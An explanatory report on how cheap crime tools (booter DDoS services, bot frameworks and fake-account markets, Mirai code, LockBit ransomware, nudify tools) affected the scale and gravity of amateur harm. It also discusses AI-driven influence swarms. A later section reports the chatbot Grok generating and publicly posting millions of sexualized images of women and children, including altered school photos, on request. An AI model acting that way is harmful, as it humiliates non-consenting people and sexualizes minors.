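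Other records from late 2022 give very different totals. A second decoy network recorded about 80,000 attacks a week, and the security company NETSCOUT recorded about 400,000, including direct ones. The booters claimed 55 million, more than half of them from two services. NETSCOUT leaves out attacks it rates as minor, probably including many short ones from booters. The booters may count every order, even those that have no effect. The highest figure is about 1,200 times the lowest, so a percentage change within one series means more than any of the totals. Hiesgen and colleagues compared such records and found that even the direction of change can be uncertain.

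### The market in 2025 and 2026

Booters have not become much cheaper. Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* that Polish police arrested four people in 2025 over six sites with prices starting at €10. NightmareStresser, which American authorities seized in September 2026, charged between €25 and €19,999. Its lowest price is close to what customers paid ten years earlier.

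But the number of accounts is far larger. NightmareStresser alone had more than 550,000 users, over ten times as many as the three booters in the table combined. Greig writes that it had been used in "hundreds" of attacks since 2022, while *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026) gives hundreds of thousands. The larger number is much more plausible for a service of this size.

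In April 2026, police from 21 countries acted against booters and their customers. PC Gamer reports that they had obtained databases with more than three million user accounts, and The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) reports that they sent more than 75,000 warnings. If 15 to 23 percent of the accounts paid, as at Asylum Stresser and VDO, then 450,000 to 690,000 did. The number of people who paid must be lower, since many customers probably used several booters over the years.

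Individual services also claim to carry out more attacks than earlier ones did. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, two of the booters seized in April, Vac Stresser and Mythical Stress, each advertised tens of thousands of attacks a day. At its height, vDOS carried out about 2,000 a day.

The most recent attack counts come from Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from attacks (and that many booters have used to protect themselves from rival booters). According to ITdaily's *Cloudflare records 31.4 Tbps attack record in quarterly report*, Cloudflare's yearly count of network-layer attacks, which clog a target's connection, tripled from 11.4 million in 2024 to 34.4 million in 2025. Cloudflare (2026) blocked 23.2 million in the first half of 2026. In its report on the third quarter, Cloudflare (2026) counts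 another 18.2 million, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. The total for the first nine months of 2026 was already a fifth higher than for all of 2025.

In the third quarter, 96 percent of these attacks ended within ten minutes and 98 percent stayed below one gigabit per second. Cloudflare reasonably calls large numbers of short attacks the "operational signature" of booters, but an attack's length does not identify the attacker. The short attacks mainly hit software companies, gambling sites and information technology firms. Few of the home users and game players who dominate the older records are likely to be Cloudflare customers, so the company's figures probably miss many typical booter attacks. Its totals can also grow because it gains customers or detects a larger share of attacks.

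Political conflict may explain some of the increase. In the 72 hours after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026, security researchers recorded 149 claims of attacks by politically motivated groups on 110 organisations. Each claim could cover many attacks, but Cloudflare blocked about 128,000 attacks a day in that half-year, so these campaigns could account for the rise only if they were much larger than the claims suggest. Giant botnets explain even less of it. Yoachimik and Pacheco, in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, counted about 14 extremely large attacks a day. These can do great damage, but they are too few to have much effect on a count in the millions.

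### How much of the growth came from amateurs?

A British court case suggests how far a booter can multiply one person's attacks. Collier and colleagues report that the teenager who ran Titaniumstresser personally carried out 594 attacks on 181 targets. The service as a whole was reportedly responsible for 1.7 million attacks, nearly 3,000 for each of his own. Few of the customers could have attacked anyone without such a service, so amateurs account for almost all of the difference.

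It is harder to establish what share of all denial-of-service attacks came from booters. Researchers who bought attacks and compared their traces with decoy records could link 26 percent of the attacks that used one common method, and 13 percent of those that used another, to particular booters. These are minimum figures, because the researchers could recognise only the booters they had paid. The fall in attacks after police closed booters gives another rough indication. When the FBI closed several large booters in December 2018, the decoys recorded about a third fewer attacks for ten weeks. After a larger operation in December 2022, Vu and colleagues found falls of 20 to 40 percent, although the season may have contributed. Many booters stayed open both times, so booters' full share of attacks was probably larger than these falls.

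The growth in attacks in 2017 and 2018 probably came mostly from amateurs, because it was concentrated in a method that booters sold and the booters' own totals rose at the same time. The evidence is weaker for 2025 and 2026, because Cloudflare's figures show short attacks but not who ordered them.

Even for the earlier period, nobody has published customer numbers over time that would show whether booters gained new customers or existing customers bought more attacks. The number of booters grew only moderately. Hutchings and Clayton found 63 in 2014, and the 48 that police seized in December 2022 were about half of those then operating. Any large increase in attacks must therefore have come mostly from more customers per booter or more attacks per customer. A reseller's program that places orders around the clock also looks like a single very active customer in a booter's records.

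## Did ready-made social bots give amateurs influence?

A booter's customer gets what he paid for as soon as the target goes offline, but someone who runs social bots usually needs other people to buy something, follow an account or change their minds, which no seller can guarantee.

The software itself became easy to get. *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019) reports that in the late 2000s, only a skilled programmer who had studied the platforms' documentation could build a bot. Ten years later, free code was available online, and some companies offered bots as a service. In *Social Bots* (2017), Grimme, Preuss and colleagues needed no more than 30 lines of code to build a Twitter bot that answered other people's posts, although its behaviour was easy to recognise as automated.

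A bot framework packages such code for reuse. It controls an account, publishes posts on a schedule, and likes, shares or follows according to simple rules. The user still has to get the accounts and often a working phone number for each, find something to post, and attract an audience.

### Free code for simple bots

For *Where Do Bots Come From?*, Kollanyi (2016) searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found 4,106 projects for Twitter bots, up from almost 100 at the end of 2009 and 1,000 in 2013. Most of the authors were not amateurs. On average they had 29 projects on the site and had joined two years before publishing their first bot. Many bots were probably experiments, since 37 percent of the projects never changed after the first day. Students at a San Francisco school published 37 of the bots as classwork.

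Only 41 projects, or 1 percent, were about politics, and most of those were harmless. One bot posted the waiting time at a border crossing between the United States and Mexico, and another mixed Donald Trump's tweets with quotations from Mussolini's autobiography. Few projects were openly for spam, but Kollanyi pointed out that most developers would not want their names on malicious code. He concluded that people without advanced programming skills could now easily use bots in politics. His data show how much code was available but not how many people ran it, and one project could be behind thousands of accounts or none.

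*Demystifying Social Bots* (Assenmacher, Clever and colleagues, 2020), a later, larger study, covered 45,018 projects from 2008 to 2019 across all the major platforms. It also covered 1,102 items for sale on the open web and on darknet markets, which buyers can reach only with special software. The researchers closely read 30 of the most active and long-lived projects. Eleven of these let users run their own bot after adjusting a few lines, and the bots did simple things such as posting, liking and following.

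More advanced bots were rare. Only 134 projects, or 0.3 percent, mentioned machine learning or similar techniques, and 37 of those contained no code or only fragments. Some of the others were text generators, but none of these produced convincing human-like posts. On the markets, 20 percent of the items advertised likes, shares and similar functions, 14 percent advertised followers or other connections, and only 2 percent advertised anything "intelligent", which usually meant automatic comments.

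Assenmacher and colleagues suggest that hiring people to run fake accounts was cheaper than developing intelligent bots. Another explanation they offer is that customers did not need intelligent bots, because simple amplification was enough.

The technical part of this finding is out of date, because a language model can now write a different post for every account and answer replies. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) cites a network of 1,140 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. Amateurs can therefore get passable content from an ordinary chatbot, but they still need accounts and an audience.

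### The market in fake accounts

Accounts have long been for sale. For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account, and merchants filled 90 percent of orders within three days. The accounts cost a little more than $5,000 in total, according to Krebs on Security.

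The merchants got past Twitter's checks on new accounts, which a beginner would have found the hardest part. Some offered 48 hours of customer support. Like the makers of free phishing kits, some also cheated their customers. Eight tried to deliver accounts they had already sold to the researchers, and one tried to sell the same 1,000 accounts three times. Six percent of the purchased accounts later became active, apparently because the merchants had resold them to someone else.

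Thomas and colleagues found patterns in how each merchant created the accounts they had bought, and used them to identify several million more. In a typical month, the 27 merchants had registered 10 to 20 percent of the new accounts that Twitter later suspended for spam. They earned an estimated $127,000 to $459,000 in a year from Twitter accounts, far less than the tens of millions that large spam businesses made. Twitter then suspended an estimated 95 percent of the fake accounts these merchants had registered. Immediately afterwards, 90 percent of newly purchased accounts were already suspended when they arrived, but within two weeks the merchants were selling working accounts again.

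Phone checks had a clearer effect on prices. A Facebook account with a confirmed phone number cost between 45 cents and $1.50, compared with 10 cents for one without. Most large platforms now ask for phone confirmation. Vendors also sell this confirmation separately. They own thousands of SIM cards and let customers receive the platform's text message on one of the numbers.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the prices of these confirmations for more than 500 platforms in every country. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, the paper behind the index, describes this trade as a central part of online manipulation that nobody had studied systematically. The table gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

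| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Britain | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Elsewhere, the cost would hardly stop an amateur. At the average price for X, confirming 1,140 accounts, the size of the AI network mentioned above, would cost $114. Thomas and colleagues saw small orders of phone confirmations advertised at 25 cents each, so the price for most large platforms has probably fallen by more than half since 2013.

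A low price does not guarantee a working account. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21 percent of the time and another's more than 90 percent. A buyer who paid the first vendor for every failed attempt would spend nearly five times the list price for each working account. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms now block many cheap virtual numbers, but they can hardly distinguish a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's.

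The researchers also found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 12 percent for Telegram accounts and 15 percent for WhatsApp accounts. They found no link for Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence campaigns were buying accounts. This would fit the difference between platforms, because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers and a campaign needs local ones, while a Facebook account from anywhere will do. But prices don't show who bought the accounts or whether anyone listened to them. The increase, about 15 cents per WhatsApp account, also would not deter many buyers.

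### The dispute over counting bots

Nobody knows how many bots there are, partly because researchers define them differently. *Bots, elections, and social media* defines bots as accounts that software mainly controls, while *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023) includes any account that is at least partly automated. If a shopkeeper writes his own posts and has a program publish them at night, his account could be a bot under the second definition but not the first.

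Detection is a bigger problem. A review from the Social Science Research Council describes early rules of thumb that identified bots by how often an account posted or how similar its posts were. Researchers disputed these rules, and bots changed over time. Posting frequency is an unreliable sign because an enthusiastic person can post all day and a bot can be programmed to post twice a week.

One widely cited estimate from 2017 classified 9 to 15 percent of active Twitter accounts as bots. Assenmacher and colleagues call counts of social bots speculation "to some extent" and caution that the detection tools behind such figures did not separate bots from people precisely enough. Thomas and colleagues cite studies from 2011 that put fraudulent accounts at 3 percent or more of active Twitter accounts. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because many bots are legitimate and people operate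 some fake accounts by hand.

Even a fairly good detector can greatly overstate the number of bots when most accounts belong to people. In an invented example, 300 of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the people. It flags 270 bots and 485 people, or 755 accounts in all. A researcher who counted every flagged account as a bot would report 7.6 percent bots instead of 3 percent, and almost two-thirds of the supposed bots would be people.

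Thomas and colleagues mostly avoided this problem because they had bought their examples and so knew they were fake. After the mass suspension, the owners of only 0.08 percent of the accounts asked Twitter to restore them, and Twitter judged 93 percent of those requests to be fraudulent too. The method was therefore very accurate for accounts sold by the 27 merchants, but it could not count bots from anyone else.

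Language models will probably make counting bots harder. Platforms often look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues point out in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) that AI-controlled accounts can vary their language and posting times, while real protest movements often produce sudden bursts of similar posts. A platform that sets its detector to catch more AI-controlled accounts may also accuse more real protesters.

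### Many followers, little measured influence

Cheap accounts are good for producing large numbers. *Market for Fake Social Network Accounts Still Booming* (Lemos, 2013) reported, from a security company's research, that 1,000 fake followers cost an average of $11 in 2013. That is about a cent each, less than the price of an account, presumably because one fake account can follow many customers. A 2022 study cited by the University of Cambridge found that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments, so a comment cost 450 times as much as a view. Someone who wants to look popular can buy views, and a scammer needs only a few victims among thousands of readers.

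Changing opinions is harder, since people have to see a message, take it seriously and not hear a better argument from someone else. In the best-known attempt, Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had far more resources than an amateur, used human staff to run fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election campaign. Research cited by Schroeder and colleagues found that one percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the agency's posts, and that there was no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency may also have wanted to spread distrust, which these measures could have missed.

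They nevertheless expect AI to overcome some of the limits of such campaigns. In their paper, which later appeared in *Science*, they define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. One person might run thousands of these agents. The agents could join separate communities and make a fringe opinion seem widely shared. Readers who judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it might then adopt it.

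The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* takes the opposite view. It reviews evidence from the 2024 elections and concludes that people had overestimated the influence of generative AI, partly because mass persuasion is difficult in itself. The review can't rule out effects from later, more capable systems. But Schroeder and colleagues don't report such effects either, and they describe the harms to democracy as conditional possibilities.

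Much of the disagreement is about whether AI agents can win an audience. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which language models changed deeply held beliefs, but the participants had agreed to read what the model wrote, while an account on a social network has to attract readers first. A small group of users accounted for most of the exposure to the Russian operation, and cheaper content alone might not have spread it more widely. If agents can build trust in a community over months, as Schroeder and colleagues expect, the Russian result will be a poor guide to what they can do. Until someone measures this outside the laboratory, the case for mass influence by amateurs remains weak.

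Harassment doesn't need a large audience, because a swarm that sends abuse to one journalist or politician only has to reach that person. The target may withdraw from public life even if the abuse persuades no one. An amateur could harass someone this way with far fewer accounts than a political campaign would need.

### Bot farms and phone farms

Hughes and colleagues studied forum posts dating up to July 2026 and found that bot farming was one of the few areas where AI had made a real difference. Even there, users described a lot of manual work, including introducing automated posts slowly and watching for bans. When a beginner asked in early 2025 how to automate an account, an experienced user recommended growing it by hand first.

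Others doubted that more automation would bring success. In 2023, forum users discussed an AI-generated influencer that was earning money. One predicted that if 5,000 people on the forum tried to copy the idea, 4,995 would fail, because the company behind the influencer had paid for bots, fake followers and a lot of advertising. Similar complaints continued in 2026, when people often announced that they had finished a project with AI and then found they couldn't make money from it.

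Phone farms, large collections of real phones used to operate many accounts, require more investment. The Cambridge researchers explain that the most reliable confirmations come from physical SIM cards and therefore need "huge banks of phones". An amateur is unlikely to build a phone farm but may be able to rent access to one. *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* describes Doublespeed, a venture-backed company that advertises running thousands of social media accounts on physical devices. The advertising is evidence that the service is for sale, but it gives little indication of how many people the accounts reach.

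Some bot operators now hope to influence chatbots as well as people. Hughes and colleagues found forum users trying to get the major chatbots to mention their companies. Some used followings they had built on Reddit, an important source for Google's AI services. In 2025, one user reported that he owned more than 30 percent of the sources ChatGPT was using to answer questions about his niche. His sources were mostly short YouTube videos, and they had not yet brought him any extra visitors.

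## When did cheap tools bring graver harm?

Apart from phishing, the abuse described so far did little harm to most victims, who might get an unwanted email or be knocked offline for five minutes. In three other cases, people used tools they had not built and did far more damage. A botnet made from free code cut off access to Twitter and Netflix in 2016, ransomware affiliates attacked hospitals, and users of the chatbot Grok produced millions of sexualized images of women and children. One possible explanation is that harm grew when the tool did the whole job, the target had no protection, and each success did serious damage.

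### Free botnet code and the Dyn outage

The Mirai botnet consisted mainly of home routers, security cameras and digital video recorders, many of which still had their factory passwords. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017) measured its growth by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for signs of infected devices. Mirai took over almost 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and controlled between 200,000 and 300,000 in September 2016. On September 21, it hit journalist Brian Krebs's website with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the size of the average attack on his site.

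Mirai's three creators were experts. They were only 20 and 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*. On September 30, 2016, one of them posted the source code on HackForums, where anyone could copy it. On October 21, another Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, a company that directed internet users to the right servers for many large websites. For several hours, people had trouble reaching Twitter, Netflix, Amazon and PayPal, or could not reach them at all.

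The attackers were after PlayStation. One of them, a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Individual Pleads Guilty to Participating in Internet-of-Things Cyberattack in 2016* reports that the group wanted to take Sony's gaming network offline. The attack data are consistent with this, because the addresses under attack at Dyn all served PlayStation. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue. Booters' customers attack gaming services every day, but this attack hit Dyn, a company that many unrelated websites depended on.

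Many people copied the code. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 sets of control servers that shared no infrastructure, although Bursztein notes in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* that some probably had the same operators. A copy evidently did not need improvements to do as well as the original botnet. The set of servers behind the Dyn attack seems to have controlled the largest botnet, slightly bigger than the original, yet the researchers found no sign that its operators had improved the software. Another set, whose software gained new features rapidly, ranked only 19th.

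The people behind the Dyn attack may have been unable to write Mirai themselves, which would make them amateurs by definition, but they had over a year of practice. The one who pleaded guilty had helped run botnets since about 2015. Court documents also date the creation of the botnet used in the attack to September and October 2016, so the group may have started before Mirai's code was public.

The release increased the number of operators much more than the number of devices. Operators competed for the same cameras and routers, and their botnets removed one another's software. The number of infected devices reached 600,000 in late November, but only after one variant used a new way into routers, and it fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. Daniel Kaye, a 29-year-old who sold hacking services, wrote that variant. According to Bursztein, Kaye was trying to control Deutsche Telekom's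 routers but accidentally knocked 900,000 of them offline. A Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitor Lonestar.

Mirai clearly stood out for the force of its attacks and for a few of its victims, but its attacks were not especially numerous. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 in five months, about as many as the booter vDOS carried out in eight days, though their count includes only attacks ordered by control servers they had identified. Very few Mirai variants grew large enough to take down a major website.

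People have continued to build on Mirai's code. One successor, Satori, used about 100,000 devices. Krebs on Security's *'Satori' IoT Botnet Operator Pleads Guilty* (2019) reports that a 21-year-old admitted to running it with at least two others. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* cites Cloudflare data in which Mirai-based traffic was the third most common type of network-layer attack in early 2025.

More recent botnets are far more powerful. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in May 2026 Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old suspected of building and running Kimwolf, a botnet of millions of devices. U.S. authorities link it to attacks of nearly 30 terabits per second, almost 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs, and say that some victims lost more than $1 million. They also say that at least one booter worked with Kimwolf. If that booter's customers could use the botnet, amateurs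 had access to its capacity, though probably only a small part at a time.

### Ransomware affiliates who earned nothing

A ransomware affiliate keeps most of the ransom, but has to break into the victim's network or buy access from someone who has already broken in. This is more work than ordering an attack from a booter, and many affiliates failed at it.

The best evidence comes from LockBit, whose systems British police and their partners took over in February 2024. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (2024) reports that 194 affiliates had used the service, of whom 148 built at least one attack and 119 negotiated with a victim. Up to 114 of the 194 never made any money, although they had paid thousands to join.

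As with free phishing kits, offenders could do a lot of damage without gaining anything. Those 114 include 39 who negotiated but apparently never received a ransom, and the agency is certain that they deployed attacks. Refusing to pay doesn't undo an attack. Paying didn't always help either, because the agency found many cases in which LockBit's software for unlocking files failed, and the group did not routinely delete stolen data after payment.

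LockBit's affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024. Their targets included over 100 hospitals and healthcare companies, and at least 2,110 victims entered some kind of negotiation. Affiliates who negotiated averaged about 18 such victims each, but some were much more active. After one affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised, provided the means to unlock the files for free, and falsely announced that it had expelled the attacker. The attacker remained an affiliate, built 127 more attacks, and collected several ransoms.

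After the police operation, the average number of LockBit attacks per month in Britain fell by 73 percent, and the number of active affiliates fell to 69. The remaining affiliates also seemed less sophisticated and did less damage. These figures cover less than three months and come from the agency that ran the operation. By the first quarter of 2026, LockBit was again one of four groups that together claimed 41 percent of all victims, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026*. According to the company, affiliates of disrupted groups have repeatedly moved to surviving ones. Most of that quarter's new groups named fewer than ten victims.

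For ransomware as a whole, claimed attacks rose in 2025 while payments fell. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. Ransomware groups claimed 50 percent more attacks than in 2024, but only 28 percent of victims paid, the lowest share on record. Chainalysis counted $820 million in payments, compared with $892 million for 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* adds that payments fell for the second year in a row, to somewhat below their 2020 and 2021 levels.

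The 8 percent fall is doubtful, because it compares a first count for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. Chainalysis first counted $813 million for 2024, and it expects the 2025 figure to rise to about $900 million as it identifies more payments. Income was nearly flat between the two first counts, while claimed attacks rose 50 percent, so the average claimed attack earned about a third less.

The rise in attacks is uncertain too. The groups' public lists mostly leave out victims who paid, so they get longer when fewer victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. But this would explain the whole increase only if the share of victims who paid had fallen from 52 percent to 28 percent in a single year, so at least some of the growth was probably real.

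Ransom payments are also a poor measure of the harm. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, three times the ransom payments Chainalysis counted worldwide that year. The median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565, which Chainalysis attributes to the groups' growing focus on larger victims.

Breaking in is the hardest step for an amateur, and it has become cheaper to buy access from someone who has already done it. The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the security company Darkweb IQ cited by The Record. But Darkweb IQ describes much of the cheap supply as "operationally constrained", so a buyer may not get far with it. Many of the small groups that appeared after the police operations also use software so badly designed that victims can recover their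 files without paying. Newcomers probably account for some of the additional attacks, but the costliest attacks still seem to require skill.

### From face swaps to a public chatbot

Sexual deepfakes, realistic fake sexual images or videos of real people, used to be a hobby for the technically skilled. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of such images on the forum 4chan, explains that the early tools put one person's face on another's body and required substantial expertise. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

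Image generators made deepfakes easier to produce. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for producing images of particular people, most of them on the model-sharing site Civitai. People had downloaded these models nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models examined in detail, 96 percent were for producing images of women, including celebrities and Instagram users with few followers.

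A downloaded model is like a kit because the user still has to run it. Each model was downloaded about 430 times on average, but people may not have made images with every model they downloaded, and one person may have downloaded many models.

"Nudify" websites turned the kit into a service, where a customer supplies a photo of someone, pays, and gets back a fake nude. *From Celebrities to Anyone* credits Gibson and colleagues with the first systematic audit of these services, which covered 20 websites. The paper concludes that the barrier to making such images is now remarkably low.

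Grok also published the images it made. Its maker, Elon Musk's company xAI, owns the social network X, where anyone could publicly ask the chatbot to alter a photo and Grok would post the result. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress women and children in photos or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 4.4 million images in the next nine days, 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

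Both the *New York Times* (Conger and colleagues) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, estimated how many of these images were sexualized. The table combines the *Times* article with details from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* and Red Hot Cyber.

| | Conger and colleagues | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| All images Grok posted | 4.4 million in 9 days | 4.6 million in 11 days |
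| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| Method | One AI model looked for women and another for sexual content; people checked a selection | An AI model classified the images; people checked all those that seemed to show children |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Sexualized images of anyone, including people in underwear or swimwear |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
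| Estimated number | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The estimates are compatible, because CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days. Its estimate of about 23,000 sexualized images of children is less precise, because it is based on only 101 such images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

Neither estimate measures how many images depicted real people without their consent, or how many users asked for them. Most of the images could have come from a few thousand very active users, or from a million users who each tried it once or twice.

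By the lower estimate, Grok produced over 40 times as many sexualized images in nine days as Mr. Deepfakes had videos at its peak. The comparison exaggerates the difference in harm, since the forum hosted sexual videos and many of Grok's images showed women in bikinis. But Grok posted its images on a large social network, where the women and people who knew them could see the pictures. One woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a picture of herself.

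The victims had also changed. Mr. Deepfakes' 43,000 videos showed only 3,800 people, an average of about 11 videos per person. Grok's users also targeted influencers, musicians and actresses, but Conger and colleagues found that other victims appeared to be everyday users of X. Red Hot Cyber reports cases in which someone had altered girls' ordinary school photos to show the girls in bikinis.

People can make a deepfake of a film star they have never met, but those most likely to have a schoolgirl's photo and want to humiliate her are people who know her, such as classmates. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X* quotes a post on X that asked readers if they had ever wanted to see "your neighbor or a girl you know without clothes". The school photos and the post suggest that classmates and neighbours have become both victims and offenders, but do not show how often this happens.

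X limited image generation to paying users on January 8, which significantly reduced the number of images. It restricted the feature further on January 14. Grok's separate app reportedly continued to produce images undressing real people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### Does the explanation fit?

Three cases that turned out badly are not enough to test the explanation, because the same conditions might also hold where little harm followed. The table therefore includes booters, whose attacks were mostly a nuisance.

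| | What the user still had to do | Protection | Typical damage from one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booters | Choose a target and pay | Little on home connections | A few minutes offline |
| Mirai's code | Set up and run the botnet | Little on the hijacked devices, often more at the target | Mostly outages of games and websites, rarely a much wider one |
| LockBit | Break into a network or buy access | Varied | Locked files and stolen data |
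| Grok | Supply a photo and type a request | None for anyone with a photo online | A humiliating image in public view |

Only Grok meets all three conditions. The devices Mirai infected were unprotected, but some of its victims had professional defences. Akamai, a large internet company, was protecting Krebs's website and withdrew its help after the attack. LockBit left the hardest step to its affiliates, and most of them made no money, but the service still caused some of the worst harm.

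The conditions therefore work better as factors in the identity for total harm than as a checklist. A tool that does the whole job increases the number of offenders, and an unprotected target increases the success rate. Together they produce many incidents, as booters did. Whether those incidents add up to grave harm depends on the damage from each one. If each incident does enough damage, a few offenders can cause grave harm. LockBit, for example, had 194 affiliates, while the booter NightmareStresser had more than 550,000 users.

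The explanation also leaves out that Mirai's floods of traffic, LockBit's locked servers and Grok's fake nudes did their damage whether or not the victim responded, unlike spam or phishing pages. Ransomware is a partial exception, because a break-in often begins with a stolen password. Booters don't need a response from the victim either, so this feature helps explain why amateurs succeeded but not why the harm was grave.

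The damage from a successful attack is also hard to predict from the tool alone. The botnet that attacked Dyn also attacked a Brazilian company's Minecraft servers, where a successful attack mainly interrupted a game. Used against Dyn, the same software made some of the world's largest websites unreachable, because they all depended on that one company.

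## Why did most buyers stay small?

More than half of LockBit's affiliates may never have earned anything, although they had the same software as those who collected ransoms. Many free phishing kits stole from their own users. Sellers usually supplied the tool but left buyers to handle several other parts of the criminal business.

Someone who steals a few hundred card numbers with a phishing kit still has to turn them into money before the banks block the cards. If he can't do that himself, he needs a partner, who may keep all the money. Selling a service of his own would mean keeping servers running and answering customers' questions, and a larger business is more likely to attract the police. Nobody has published the incomes of a representative group of buyers, so the evidence on these obstacles comes from prices, sales records and interviews.

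### Why stolen cards were so cheap

In the 2000s, people traded stolen card numbers, phishing kits and hijacked computers in public chat channels. The security company Symantec estimated in 2008 that the cards on offer were worth $5.3 billion, but sellers were asking only 50 cents to $12 per card. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio asked why anyone would sell a card for 50 cents if it gave access to $2,000.

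They argue that buyers could not tell honest sellers from "rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing of value. Even a seller with a real card number could sell it to ten people. There were no refunds, and a seller with a bad reputation could come back under a new name.

Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Suppose that the values of stolen accounts to their holders are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and that each account is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every account could then be sold at a profit to both sides. But if the price is $60, only people whose accounts are worth less than $60 to them will sell. The average account on offer is then worth $30 to its seller and $45 to a buyer, so no sensible buyer pays $60. If the price drops to $45, the holders of better accounts stop selling and the average falls again. Nobody trades at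 any price, because the average account on offer is always worth too little to a buyer, at most three-quarters of the price.

Real buyers did sometimes take the risk, so Herley and Florêncio treat cheating as a tax on every purchase. In their example, a card sells for $3.50, a good one yields $35 because banks stop 90 percent of the fraud, and buyers insist on doubling their money. If *q* is the share of cards that come from cheats, then

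$35 × (1 − *q*) − $3.50 = $3.50

and *q* is 0.8. For every 1,000 cards sold, buyers make $3,500, cheats $2,800 and honest sellers $700.

The 80 percent figure depends heavily on how much fraud banks are assumed to stop. If they stopped 98 percent, a good card would yield $7, and the same calculation would give no cheats. Direct evidence of cheating was limited. In one channel, 22 percent of the card numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic check that real numbers pass. None of the market studies that Herley and Florêncio reviewed had confirmed a completed sale.

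They conclude that there were two tiers. People with reliable partners avoided the tax and probably made most of the profit, and they had no reason to share it with a newcomer who offered only what anyone could buy. Everyone else had to use the open channels, where goods were easy to get but hard to turn into money. Spamdot.biz, which required referrals from new members, seems to have belonged to the upper tier. Lusthaus (2025) writes that many offenders now belong to groups that resemble firms, such as those behind the 2021 ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline and the software company Kaseya.

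This problem largely doesn't apply to booters. A customer can quickly see whether the target has gone offline, and if the booter doesn't work, he has lost only a few dollars.

### What anonymous markets sold

Silk Road, which opened in 2011, and the anonymous markets that followed it made cheating harder. Buyers left reviews, administrators enforced rules, and markets could hold a payment until the goods arrived. If cheating had been the main obstacle, newcomers should then have been able to buy every part of a criminal business.

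In *Plug and Prey?* (2018), van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues tested this with records from eight such markets between 2011 and 2017. They identified the components that criminal businesses need, used a classification program to sort 44,000 listings by component, and took the number of customer reviews as the minimum number of sales.

Components for criminal businesses brought in a little over $8 million in six years, about 93 percent of it from a category called cash-out. The other nine categories, including malware, botnets and hosting, earned about $610,000 together. Customers spent over four times as much, $2.6 million, on guides to things like "making money" and "scamming". The researchers counted these guides separately, as a consumer product.

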